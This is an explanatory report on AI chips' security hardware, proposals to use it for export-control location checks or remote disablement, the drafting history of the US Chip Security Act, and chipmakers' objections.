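# Chipmaker and customer resistance to using AI chips' security hardware for government control

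## Security hardware in AI chips and the government uses proposed for it

The processors that train and run large AI models carry security hardware that lets a customer confirm that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with the software that controls it. US lawmakers now also want a way to confirm where exported chips are, and some researchers have proposed that governments should be able to disable chips remotely, a power critics call a "kill switch". The dispute is over whether customers can still trust hardware built to protect them if governments also use it to monitor or overrule them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, wrote in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", which it said would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). A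 backdoor is a hidden or mandated way into a system that the system's owner does not control. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to run Nvidia's own software for verifying the location of their chips.

### How a root of trust works

Every AI chip runs firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and controls its circuits. Someone who can replace the firmware can read or alter whatever passes through the chip, and programs running on top of it cannot reliably detect the change. The firmware therefore has to be checked by something that nobody can rewrite. This is the root of trust, a small, protected part of the chip that holds its secret keys and checks its firmware before anything else runs.

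At the factory, Nvidia burns a different private key into the fuses of each H100, one of its data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip). Fuses are elements that a manufacturer can write only once. Nvidia keeps the matching public key and uses it to issue a certificate, which serves as a signed statement that it made the chip. Only the chip can sign messages with the private key, but anyone with the certificate can check the signatures.

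When the chip powers on, code permanently fixed in it checks the manufacturer's digital signature on the first piece of firmware and blocks the firmware if the check fails. The code also computes and stores a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes. Each piece of firmware then does the same for the next one before handing over control. Engineers call the signature check "secure boot" and the fingerprinting "measured boot".

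CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, which describes an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, ties the fingerprints to the keys themselves. The chip starts from a secret $s_0$ that descends from a random seed in its fuses. It then computes

$$s_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_0;\ h_1, d)$$

where HMAC is a standard function for mixing a secret with other data, $h_1$ is the hash of the first firmware, and $d$ records the chip's security state, including whether anyone has unlocked its debugging features. (An unlocked chip can let an operator read a customer's data in the clear.) The next secret, $s_2$, mixes $s_1$ with the hash of the firmware that follows. At each stage the chip derives a fresh signing key from the current secret. Altered firmware therefore ends up with a different key from the genuine version, and it has no way to compute the genuine one.

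The last step is attestation, in which the chip signs a statement proving its identity and which firmware it is running. The recipient checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the firmware's fingerprints with those of approved firmware.

Suppose a company wants to run a model over patient records on an H100 that it rents from a cloud provider. It does not want the provider's staff to be able to read the records. On Nvidia's account of the process, the following happens:

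1. The provider switches the GPU into its confidential mode and resets it. The GPU's firmware wipes the memory and sets up a hardware firewall against outside access.
2. The tenant's own software runs in a protected area of the server's main processor, which the provider cannot read. From there, Nvidia's driver opens a secure session with the GPU and collects its certificate and attestation report.
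3. The tenant checks the certificate with Nvidia's certificate authority, to establish that Nvidia made the chip, and asks another Nvidia service whether the certificate has since lost its validity.
4. The tenant has the report verified, either by Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service or on its own machines. Local checking suits sites with no internet connection, but it may rely on stale information about revoked certificates.
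5. If everything passes, the tenant sends the records, which travel to the GPU in encrypted form. If anything fails, it keeps them back.

This arrangement, called confidential computing, runs a cloud customer's work in a protected state that the cloud's operator cannot read. The company that owns the machine is outside what Nvidia calls the trust boundary, while Nvidia itself is inside it. The customer relies on Nvidia's keys, firmware and reference values, and can inspect little of this. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct the system from scattered disclosures and from experiments on its only open-source component, the GPU's kernel module. The paper offers reasoned speculation about the parts that experiments could not reach.

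Nvidia also receives information from each check that goes through its servers. Its January 2025 terms for the research and development version of the service provide for collecting the customer's IP address and the certificates that uniquely identify the GPU. Nvidia can receive information even when a customer uses another company's verifier. When Intel's service checks a protected processor and an Nvidia GPU together, for example, Intel forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. Nvidia may therefore already have a record linking a particular chip to a network address, which roughly indicates the chip's location, although the checks are meant to reassure the tenant.

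### What the hardware was built for

Nvidia added these protections over several generations of chips. The V100 authenticated its firmware, and later designs added firmware encryption and a way to revoke old versions. The H100 added the on-chip root of trust and was the first GPU to support confidential computing. Nvidia says the main reasons to attest a GPU are to prove that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware, and to confirm that the chip is properly isolated before it receives sensitive data and code.

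Buyers need proof that a chip is genuine because many people handle it between the factory and the data center. One of them could substitute a counterfeit, load doctored firmware, or copy the chip's secret to impersonate it later. To protect against a copied secret, the Caliptra specification gives the buyer two 16-byte slots of unused fuses to fill with random values after delivery. At the next restart, the chip uses these values to derive a new identity that a thief who copied the factory secret cannot reproduce. The buyer still has to be careful when registering the new identity, because the thief could try to pass off a forged one in its place.

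Caliptra's public record shows what the industry wanted from a root of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project and published its first specification in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, where data-centre operators and their suppliers develop shared designs. That December it joined CHIPS Alliance (2022), a Linux Foundation consortium for open-source hardware, which took over the open implementation. Before Caliptra, each manufacturer built its own root of trust, with different security properties, and cloud companies added separate security chips to the motherboard to make up for the differences. The Open Compute Project's launch statement, *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip*, presents a common design as the remedy and argues that confidential computing requires each chip to prove that it is trustworthy. In the same statement, Microsoft's Mark Russinovich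 said that low-level hardware security needed more transparency.

Much of the push for Caliptra came from buyers. SemiAnalysis talked to engineers at the launch and predicted in *Caliptra* that Microsoft and Google would insist on a Caliptra-based root of trust in all the computing, networking and storage-controller chips they bought for their data centres. The four founders run the project as its technical committee and settle major issues by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) slides, though anyone may contribute to the design or build it into a chip.

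Caliptra's stated objective is to define the root-of-trust functions that every device in a cloud platform must have. Under supply-chain security, the specification lists two uses, neither of which involves a government: keeping firmware genuine and letting the platform's owner configure the chip securely. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023), a security review commissioned by Microsoft, summarises the purpose in much the same way. The manufacturer signs firmware to vouch for it, and the owner signs it to authorise it. If the owner's key is in the chip's fuses, Caliptra will not start firmware that lacks the owner's signature, so the manufacturer cannot change that firmware alone.

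### Why governments want more from it

Government interest comes mainly from export controls. In October 2022 and October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, using performance thresholds to decide which chips need permission. These rules are much easier to apply at the point of sale than afterwards. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that they depend on someone being able to tell who is using a chip after it has shipped and whether it passed through a third country on the way to a forbidden buyer. The rules provide no way to find this out.

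Diversion is the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow. For example, a company in a permitted country might buy chips lawfully and then resell them to a buyer in China. Park (2026) reported in *Nvidia Blocks China's AI Chip Detour*, for the Korean outlet iNews24, that in November 2026 the Commerce Department put the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba on an export-control list. Park also describes a route that involves no smuggling, in which a Chinese company can rent time on advanced chips in a South-East Asian data centre and use them over the internet. A location check would not detect this, because the chip has not moved.

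Nvidia already visits customers' sites after shipment to check that products are where they should be. Each visit takes staff and covers only one site. Security hardware that lets a chip prove its identity over a network looks like a cheaper way to do the same job.

### Location checks

A location check tests whether a chip is at the location given by its owner or in its export licence. A person can do this by reading serial numbers in a data centre. The proposals that involve security hardware would do it remotely, for instance by timing how quickly a chip answers a signal from a known place. Remote checks need attestation to confirm that the answer comes from the right chip. Otherwise, an owner who had sold a GPU to a smuggler could let another machine reply in its place.

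O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that such checks could also help the owner by giving it a cheap way to show that it still has the chips. They argue that a government able to see where chips end up would have less reason to extend export controls to third countries. In the United States, the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require ways to verify whether exported chips have been diverted. The bill was under negotiation in November 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, according to Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

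Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which monitors data-centre chips, shows how closely a location check can be tied to ordinary attestation. Nvidia first offered the software as an opt-in service. A small program on the customer's server gathers the GPU's signed measurements, using the same attestation technology as confidential computing, and sends them to Nvidia's verification service, which returns a pass or a fail. The program only reads data and cannot change how the chip runs. The attestation part works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older generation that includes the H100. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that Fleet Intelligence would be compulsory for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

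| | Ordinary attestation | Location check |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The tenant or owner | A regulator such as BIS, or a chipmaker that requires the check |
| Who learns the answer | The tenant or owner, and the chipmaker if its service does the checking | The owner, the regulator, and the chipmaker if its service does the checking |
| Who can act on it | The tenant, by withholding its data | The regulator, by investigating or refusing further licences |

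In both columns the chip itself goes on working whatever the answer.

### Remote disablement

Remote disablement means stopping or slowing a chip by a decision made by someone other than its owner. The best-developed proposals do this with licences that expire, which O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing. A chip works only while it holds a valid licence, and the issuer can stop it by declining to renew. The issuer does not need to contact the chip to stop it, so disconnecting it from the internet would not keep it running for long.

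Ansari describes one design for this, by the researcher James Petrie. Thousands of tiny security blocks are spread across the chip, and each controls circuitry that the chip needs to work. Each block holds a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes. To refill it, the block generates a random number and accepts only a licence with a valid signature from the issuer. The random number prevents the owner from reusing a licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. In a related design by Petrie and others, a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure would supervise the chip, and they suggest Caliptra as one possible basis for it.

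| | Ordinary attestation | Remote disablement by licence |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The tenant or owner | Circuits on the chip, which test for a valid licence |
| Who learns the answer | The tenant or owner, and the chipmaker if its service does the checking | The owner, when the chip stops or slows, and the issuer, who knows which licences it has withheld |
| Who can act on it | The tenant, by withholding its data | The licence issuer, by refusing renewal against the owner's wishes |

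Governments might want this power because a location check only tells them that a chip has gone missing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if chips stopped working in forbidden countries, companies could keep selling to third countries that might otherwise face controls. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) includes "hardware-based remote enforcement" among policymakers' options, but notes that its many authors disagreed about which options were desirable. It also warns that governing AI through its chips could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power in few hands.

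Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but Ansari surveyed the literature in April 2026 and found no working prototype of licensing circuits like Petrie's. Ansari cites one estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips in use to have them.

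## What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make the US Commerce Department require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have been diverted. The original bill, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have required location verification for every covered chip. House members have since rewritten the bill several times, and under the later versions Commerce could accept inspections or a company's own statement instead of a signal from the chip. No version requires or forbids remote disablement, although the original bill could have led to it. As of 5 December 2026, the Act was still not law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

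### How the text changed

Cotton's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), dates from 8 May 2025. A week later Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) with seven co-sponsors, four of them Democrats. The copy of Huizenga's bill in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*Chip Security Act 2025*, 2025) matches Cotton's almost word for word. The main difference is that Cotton's bill would have the Commerce Department study further mechanisms together with the Defense Department.

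The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text from July, made most of the changes relevant here. ("ANS" stands for "amendment in the nature of a substitute", which replaces a bill's whole text.) In August, Huizenga reworked it into the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a proposed addition to that year's defence bill. The amendment was a rough discussion draft. It set the deadline for a report to Congress a year before the deadline for the study the report was meant to describe, and it still contained a drafter's query: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

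Neither draft became law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new substitute in March 2026. In June, Huizenga offered a revised version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the next defence bill.

| Version | What Commerce must require | Deadline | Can inspections or company statements replace a signal from the chip? | Reports to BIS | Remote disablement |
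|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills of May 2025 (S. 1705 and H.R. 3447) | Location verification | 180 days | No such alternative listed | Mandatory, on credible information of diversion or tampering | Commerce must study ways to modify illicitly acquired chips, and must require any further mechanism it finds appropriate |
| Draft substitute, July 2025 | Location verification | One year | Yes | As in May 2025 | Study item gone; nothing directs Commerce to require a "kill switch" |
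| Amendment, August 2025 | A mechanism that "permits" location verification | One year | Yes | As in May 2025 | As in July 2025 |
| Committee text, March 2026 | Reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern | One year | Yes | Mandatory, whenever a check cannot rule out diversion | Probably as in July 2025 |
| Amendment, June 2026 | As in March 2026, so far as consistent with Commerce's own recommendations | One year, after a report at 210 days | Yes | Optional, same trigger as in March 2026 | As in July 2025 |
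| Defence bill, December 2026 | Location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to press reports | Text unreleased on 4 December | Apparently yes | Text unreleased | Text unreleased |

### Which chips it covers

US export rules sort goods by classification number. The bills of May 2025 cover 3A090 and 4A090, the numbers for advanced AI chips and for computers that contain them, along with some related numbers and any successors. The July 2025 draft allowed Commerce to narrow the coverage to products marketed for AI data centres. The June 2026 amendment excludes ordinary central processors, network switches that mainly route traffic, and anything neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

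The duty would apply when a chip leaves the United States, moves from one foreign country to another, or changes hands within a foreign country, so a Malaysian cloud company's resale of its GPUs would count. A chip already installed abroad that nobody moves or sells would seem to escape the requirement, but every version since May 2025 would still authorise the Commerce Department to verify an exported chip's owner and location. Drafts since July 2025 exempt companies that only manufacture chips to other firms' designs, which puts the burden on designers such as Nvidia.

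The required check also became narrower. Under the original bills, Commerce would require "location verification", and exporters would have to report a chip found anywhere other than the place named in the licence application. Under the March and June 2026 texts, a check would only need to detect whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". The June text defines this as a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce adds. A check built to the 2026 wording could therefore fail to flag chips moved from Malaysia to Japan without permission, though the move might still break the terms of the export licence.

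### What counts as a chip security mechanism

The original bills defined a "chip security mechanism" broadly, as a software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. But they required the chip to be "outfitted with" the mechanism before export, and the mechanism to "implement location verification". A yearly visit by an auditor seems unlikely to meet those requirements.

The July 2025 draft replaced "outfitted with" by "secured by" and added a list of examples, which later versions kept with small changes:

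- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site;
- periodic statements by a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary that all the chips are accounted for, provided Commerce is satisfied that the company keeps continuous and secure control of them;
- "ping-based" location verification, in which a trusted server at a known place exchanges signals with the chip;
- any other mechanism that Commerce finds can establish the chip's whereabouts with significant confidence.

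Only the ping requires a response from the chip. The Congressional Budget Office's May 2026 cost estimate of the committee text, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), likewise described the mechanisms as "potentially including on-site audits, legal attestations, or location trackers". The June 2026 amendment lets any firm that Commerce considers reliable use the company statement, wherever it is headquartered. American companies that use this route must also show that they control the repair and disposal of their chips, because a GPU written off as broken is easy to lose track of.

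As Rehman points out, Commerce would choose from the list, so exporters could not just pick the cheapest item. Under the June amendment, Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company with its own data centre in Malaysia might only have to sign a periodic statement, while a nearby Malaysian neocloud had to answer pings. Commerce could also require pings from every company or from none.

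Supporters describe the bill quite differently. On the eve of the committee vote, FDD Action told House members in a lobbying appeal, *Action Alert* (2026), that chip manufacturers would have to implement "technical security measures". Elizabeth Warren said at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), published on the Pakistani site Paktechstan. No draft since July 2025 would guarantee such tagging.

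Rehman argues that the audits are weak as well as optional. The text calls them "periodic", which does not rule out fixed dates, and an owner who knows when inspectors are coming has time to hide the evidence. Rehman does not claim legal training, but the wording supports the point. Commerce could fix this by requiring unannounced visits in its regulations.

The July 2025 draft limits what Commerce would have to require of the hardware, saying that nothing in the Act directs it to mandate a "hardware-based location verification mechanism". In June 2026 this became a mechanism that "requires physical changes to hardware". The change matters for the root of trust because a ping that the chip signs with its factory key relies on hardware. A chipmaker could have used the July wording to argue that the Act did not call for such a ping. The June wording would not cover the ping if the chip already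 has the key, since no physical change is needed.

### Deadlines and the duty to report

The May 2025 bills gave Commerce 180 days from enactment to impose the requirement, and all later drafts give it a year. Under the June 2026 amendment, Commerce would begin on the day of enactment to assess possible mechanisms, their costs and the incentives that might persuade industry to adopt them. It would report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 and issue a final rule within a year. If the president signed the Act at the end of December 2026, the report would be due in late July 2027 and the final rule in late December.

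The assessment affects the scope of the requirement as well as the timetable. Under the March 2026 text, Commerce had to require reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", whereas the June text requires it to do so "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in its own report. Commerce could therefore weaken the requirement by recommending very little.

All the full drafts and the March text limit the first requirement to techniques feasible on the date of enactment. A method that became practical six months after enactment would have to wait for the later round of enhancements. The Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade group, called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has said that Nvidia's staff privately told him they could meet the mandates, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia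 Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The duty to report changed in two opposite directions. In the bills of May 2025, it falls on anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export the chips. These exporters must promptly tell BIS, but only if they obtain credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user, or has been tampered with, including attempts to fake its location.

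The March 2026 text, which Rehman quotes at length, would require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has *not* gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time to repair the mechanism. This requirement is much broader than the one in the 2025 bills. If Commerce chose pings as the mechanism and a customer left a crate of GPUs unplugged in a warehouse for months, the March text would probably require a report even if nobody suspected theft, while the 2025 bills would not. The June amendment then let Commerce leave the reporting requirement out by changing a final rule that "includes" it to one that "may include" it.

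Not every change favoured industry. All versions let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. The May 2025 bills let it demand the necessary information from licence holders, and the June 2026 amendment extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding the chips. Rehman objects that Commerce is not required to keep the record. CBO found a similarly wide duty to supply information in the committee text and expected it to cost companies less than $214 million a year, the threshold at which the law treats such a mandate as significant. CBO also expected BIS to refuse more export licences because of the bill. It estimated that the agency would need ten more full-time staff and $12 million through 2031, which suggests that BIS would not do most of the checking itself.

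The original bills have no waiver, but later versions would let Commerce set the requirements aside. The drafts of July and August 2025 allow this if Commerce has first extended US export controls to competing foreign-made chips and found that this did not solve the problem. The June 2026 amendment drops the need to extend controls first. Instead, Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export-control powers have failed to deal with a large supply of foreign chips not covered by the rules. Commerce would also have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days in advance, up from seven days in the 2025 drafts.

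### Whether any version allows remote disablement

Besides location checks, the May 2025 bills would require Commerce to study additional mechanisms within a year of enactment. One aim is to "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorised use of the chips. The topics include "workload verification", meaning ways to confirm what kind of computing a chip is doing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Such methods could include making a smuggled chip stop or slow down. Commerce would have to require any mechanism it judged appropriate on exported chips within two years of finishing the study.

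The original bills told Commerce to consider requiring remote disablement, and obliged the department to impose it if it assessed the idea favourably. Congress would not have needed to vote again. Critics who read a "kill switch" into the bill in the summer of 2025 therefore had a basis in the text for their worry.

The July 2025 draft removed the items on workloads and on modifying functionality. It also added a rule of construction, a clause on how to interpret the rest of the law. Under this clause, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to "require any chip security mechanisms that may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) The August 2025 and June 2026 amendments contain nearly the same clause. The March 2026 committee text probably did too, since the clause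 appears in the drafts before and after it, but Rehman's quotations from that text don't include its rules of construction.

The clause establishes that the Act does not order Commerce to require a kill switch, but it does not prohibit Commerce from requiring one. Whether Commerce could choose to do so depends on its other powers.

The June 2026 amendment leaves some room for Commerce to require disablement. Within two years of enactment, Commerce must study "enhancements" to the first mechanisms, and it "may" require those it finds appropriate within two years of completing the study. The study still covers any method that Commerce considers suitable for preventing unauthorised use, and a future secretary could argue that disablement qualifies. The amendment also leaves Commerce's other export-control powers intact, so if the department can already make disablement a condition of an export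 licence, it would keep that power.

A company that challenged such an order would have good arguments as well. The enhancements are supposed to improve mechanisms for verifying whether a chip has been diverted, and switching a chip off doesn't verify that. Congress would also have named the kill switch as an example of what the Act does not call for. And the drafters used the same wording, that nothing directs the secretary to do something, for matters they evidently meant to put beyond the secretary's power, such as applying the requirements to chips inside the United States. A court might well conclude that they meant to exclude disablement too. But the text does not explicitly rule it out, and a sponsor could settle the question by replacing "direct" with "authorize".

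The study has become slower and weaker. Under the May 2025 bills, new mechanisms could become compulsory up to three years after enactment, with one year for the study and two for the rule. The March and June 2026 texts allow four years, and Commerce need not require any mechanisms even then. Rehman assumes that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which still opposed the bill, lengthened the deadlines. Huizenga has partly acknowledged this, saying the bill benefited from the administration's technical assistance and "industry feedback", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

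### Passage through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The official action line, which wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* reproduces, gives the vote as "Yeas and Nays: 42 - 0", and Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* has the same figures. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) instead reported a voice vote that afternoon, which would leave no record of individual positions. The recorded count is more reliable. House committees often postpone recorded votes until the end of a session, which may explain the earlier report of a voice vote.

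Huizenga then turned to the defence bill, submitting his June amendment to the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments reach the floor. By mid-October the House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two bills. A letter published by the conservative think tank American Compass urged House leaders to keep three chip export-control provisions that were "reportedly" already in the Senate manager's amendment, a package of changes assembled by a bill's floor managers. In mid-November Newsroom America still described the Chip Security Act as one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate text.

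Cotton's bill had sat in the Senate Banking Committee since its introduction. The committee's chair, South Carolina Republican Tim Scott, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December 2026, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures.

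Congress is considering two other bills alongside the Chip Security Act. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of advanced chipmaking equipment and give allied countries 150 days to align their own controls.

Negotiators had not released the combined defence bill when Faisal wrote on 4 December, though Bloomberg expected it within days. Faisal wrote that the Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced chips shipped abroad. If the final wording matches that summary, counting the chips in a data centre could still replace a signal from the chips. The summary does not include the clause on kill switches. Both chambers still have to pass the bill and the president has to sign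 it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

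## The chipmakers' case against built-in controls

Nvidia and the trade associations that represent it have opposed compulsory controls in chips since 2025. They continued to campaign against the Chip Security Act after its drafters stopped insisting on a signal from the chip. Nvidia makes its case most fully in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post of 5 August 2025 by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. The post came out in English and Chinese shortly after Chinese regulators summoned the company over the H20, a reduced-performance AI chip made for China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Reber was therefore probably writing both for Chinese officials who suspected that the chips already had hidden controls and for American politicians who wanted to add controls.

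At least one of those politicians did want chips that could be blocked from working. Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, told Reuters in May 2025 that he planned a bill to track exported chips and stop them from starting up without a proper licence.

### Nvidia's argument

Reber's target is any built-in control that could "remotely disable GPUs without user knowledge and consent". His argument has four premises:

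1. A control that lets an outsider disable a chip is a vulnerability, because hackers and hostile states can try to use it too. When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors, governments and companies worked together to remove them. Reber thinks the same principle should apply to an opening that someone creates on purpose.
2. A single control built into every chip could fail everywhere at once. Good security relies on "defense in depth", which means layering safeguards so that no one failure can bring down a system. Nvidia's GPUs run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as data centres, so a failure could do harm far outside AI.
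3. Users lose confidence in a chip once they know that a government has a way into it, whether or not anyone has misused it. Reber's example is the Clipper chip, a US encryption chip of 1993 with built-in government access.
4. US technology then loses the trust of the world, which damages the American economy and national security.

Reber asserts the last premise without estimating how many sales Nvidia would lose, or to whom. But the commercial argument doesn't depend on the security argument. A Malaysian cloud company might refuse a chip because Washington could use its kill switch, even if no one else could.

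The comparison with Spectre and Meltdown is weaker than it looks because those flaws were accidents that served no purpose, and removing them took away nothing governments wanted. A disabling mechanism would have a purpose, so the question is whether engineers could protect it well enough to justify the risk. Reber's best reason for doubting this is the second premise, because someone who stole the means of controlling the mechanism would not need to find a separate flaw in each hospital or data centre.

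His list of uses also goes well beyond the products that Congress now proposes to cover. The June 2026 amendment excludes products that are not designed or marketed for data centres, so it would probably exempt the GPU in a CT scanner.

### What the post rules out

Reber objects to controls that are secret, permanently wired into the chip, or beyond the user's power to refuse. His objections clearly apply to licensing circuits like those James Petrie has proposed, which would not have to be secret but would be permanent and impossible for the owner to override. They would also apply to most ways of carrying out Foster's latest plan, which he described to MIT Technology Review in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, he intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check of the licence before the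 chip could connect.

Nothing in the post counts against inspections or signed company statements, which leave the chip alone.

Nvidia's post never mentions location checks, so the company's position on them is less clear. In the closest passage, Reber responds to people who had cited "find my phone" and "remote wipe" as models for a GPU kill switch. He writes that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". He also defends diagnostic and monitoring software that customers run with their knowledge and consent. A location service that customers choose to install would meet these criteria. Fleet Intelligence was such a service when Nvidia first offered it.

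A compulsory location check delivered as software falls between the two cases. The owner would know about it and the chip would need no new circuits, but the owner could not refuse it. Reber's requirement that software be optional counts against such a check, but most of his reasons concern hardware that can shut a chip down. The post also promises "no spyware", but Reber never defines the word, so it is unclear whether the promise rules out such a check. Nvidia has since created this case by making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

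Both supporters of the bill and journalists have read the post loosely. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal by an advocacy group that backs the bill, argues that location software under the owner's control would not be a backdoor, and quotes Reber's sentence about software features as support. The quotation begins just after the word "optional", which a legal requirement would contradict. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had urged policymakers to abandon proposals for hardware-level tracking, which Reber may well have hoped for but did not write.

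### The trade associations' objections

The trade associations did attack location checks directly. Their objections concern feasibility, security, trust and cost.

Seven associations questioned the feasibility of location checks in a letter to the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 21 July 2025, two weeks before Reber's post. The signatories included the Semiconductor Industry Association and groups representing wireless carriers and consumer-electronics makers. They objected that nobody had tested the checks across the world's data centres, or against owners determined to cheat. They argued that a demonstration in a controlled setting reveals little about tracking tens of millions of chips and servers, some already in use. Many data centres have intermittent internet access or none, so their chips could not answer a signal. Location checks also would not stop a Chinese company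 from renting computing power abroad or sending staff there to use it.

The associations wanted Congress to give enforcement agencies more money first. They also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency for technical standards, to lead a feasibility review before lawmakers imposed any requirements. They thought the law should require particular technology only as a last resort.

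CAIS Action Fund calls the demand for validation "at a global deployment scale" a catch-22, because the associations oppose deployment and then cite the lack of it as evidence that the technology won't work. This criticism is fair for global validation, which without a mandate could happen only if chipmakers and their customers volunteered. But the associations also made smaller requests that avoid this problem, such as trials against people trying to fake a chip's location. Their objection about isolated data centres is now much weaker, because every draft from July 2025 onwards would let Commerce accept an audit instead.

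In March 2026, before the committee voted, the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) restated the objection. In it, John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said its members could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". The term "on-chip" fits the original bills but not the later drafts, which Commerce could satisfy without using any mechanism on the chip. Neuffer could reply that Commerce could still choose to use signals from the chip, and that chipmakers would have to prepare for that.

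Nvidia's own staff seemed less doubtful in the private talks that Foster has described. He says their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account. CAIS Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". These remarks make it hard to accept "potentially infeasible" as a description of what the largest chipmaker could deliver, but they do not show that such a check would withstand a determined smuggler or that Nvidia's competitors could build one as easily.

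The Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes the security objection to location checks that Reber left out. In its analysis of the original bills, the Center points out that companies sell the same chips at home and to allies as they do elsewhere. An attacker who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism might therefore discover where the US government and military keep their AI chips. This danger is narrower than the one Reber describes, because knowing where a chip is does not let anyone stop it or read its data. But the location of a secret military data centre could itself be valuable to an attacker.

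The fullest version of the trust objection is *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, a DQIndia article by Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include cloud and software companies as well as hardware makers. Flynn accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but he objects to a government requiring it. He argues that foreign buyers would see growing American control over the technology, Chinese companies would advertise their own products as "tracking-free", and countries that should be core customers of US companies would turn to the alternatives. He wants Congress to give BIS more staff and money instead.

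Flynn calls allies' existing worries about US technology "unfounded". The argument therefore rests on how buyers perceive the chips, which better engineering might not change. A public explanation might help, but an industry group that warns of "tracking" could also spread the suspicion it fears. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reaches a similar but milder conclusion, that policies like the Act could erode trust in US chips if lawmakers do not calibrate them carefully.

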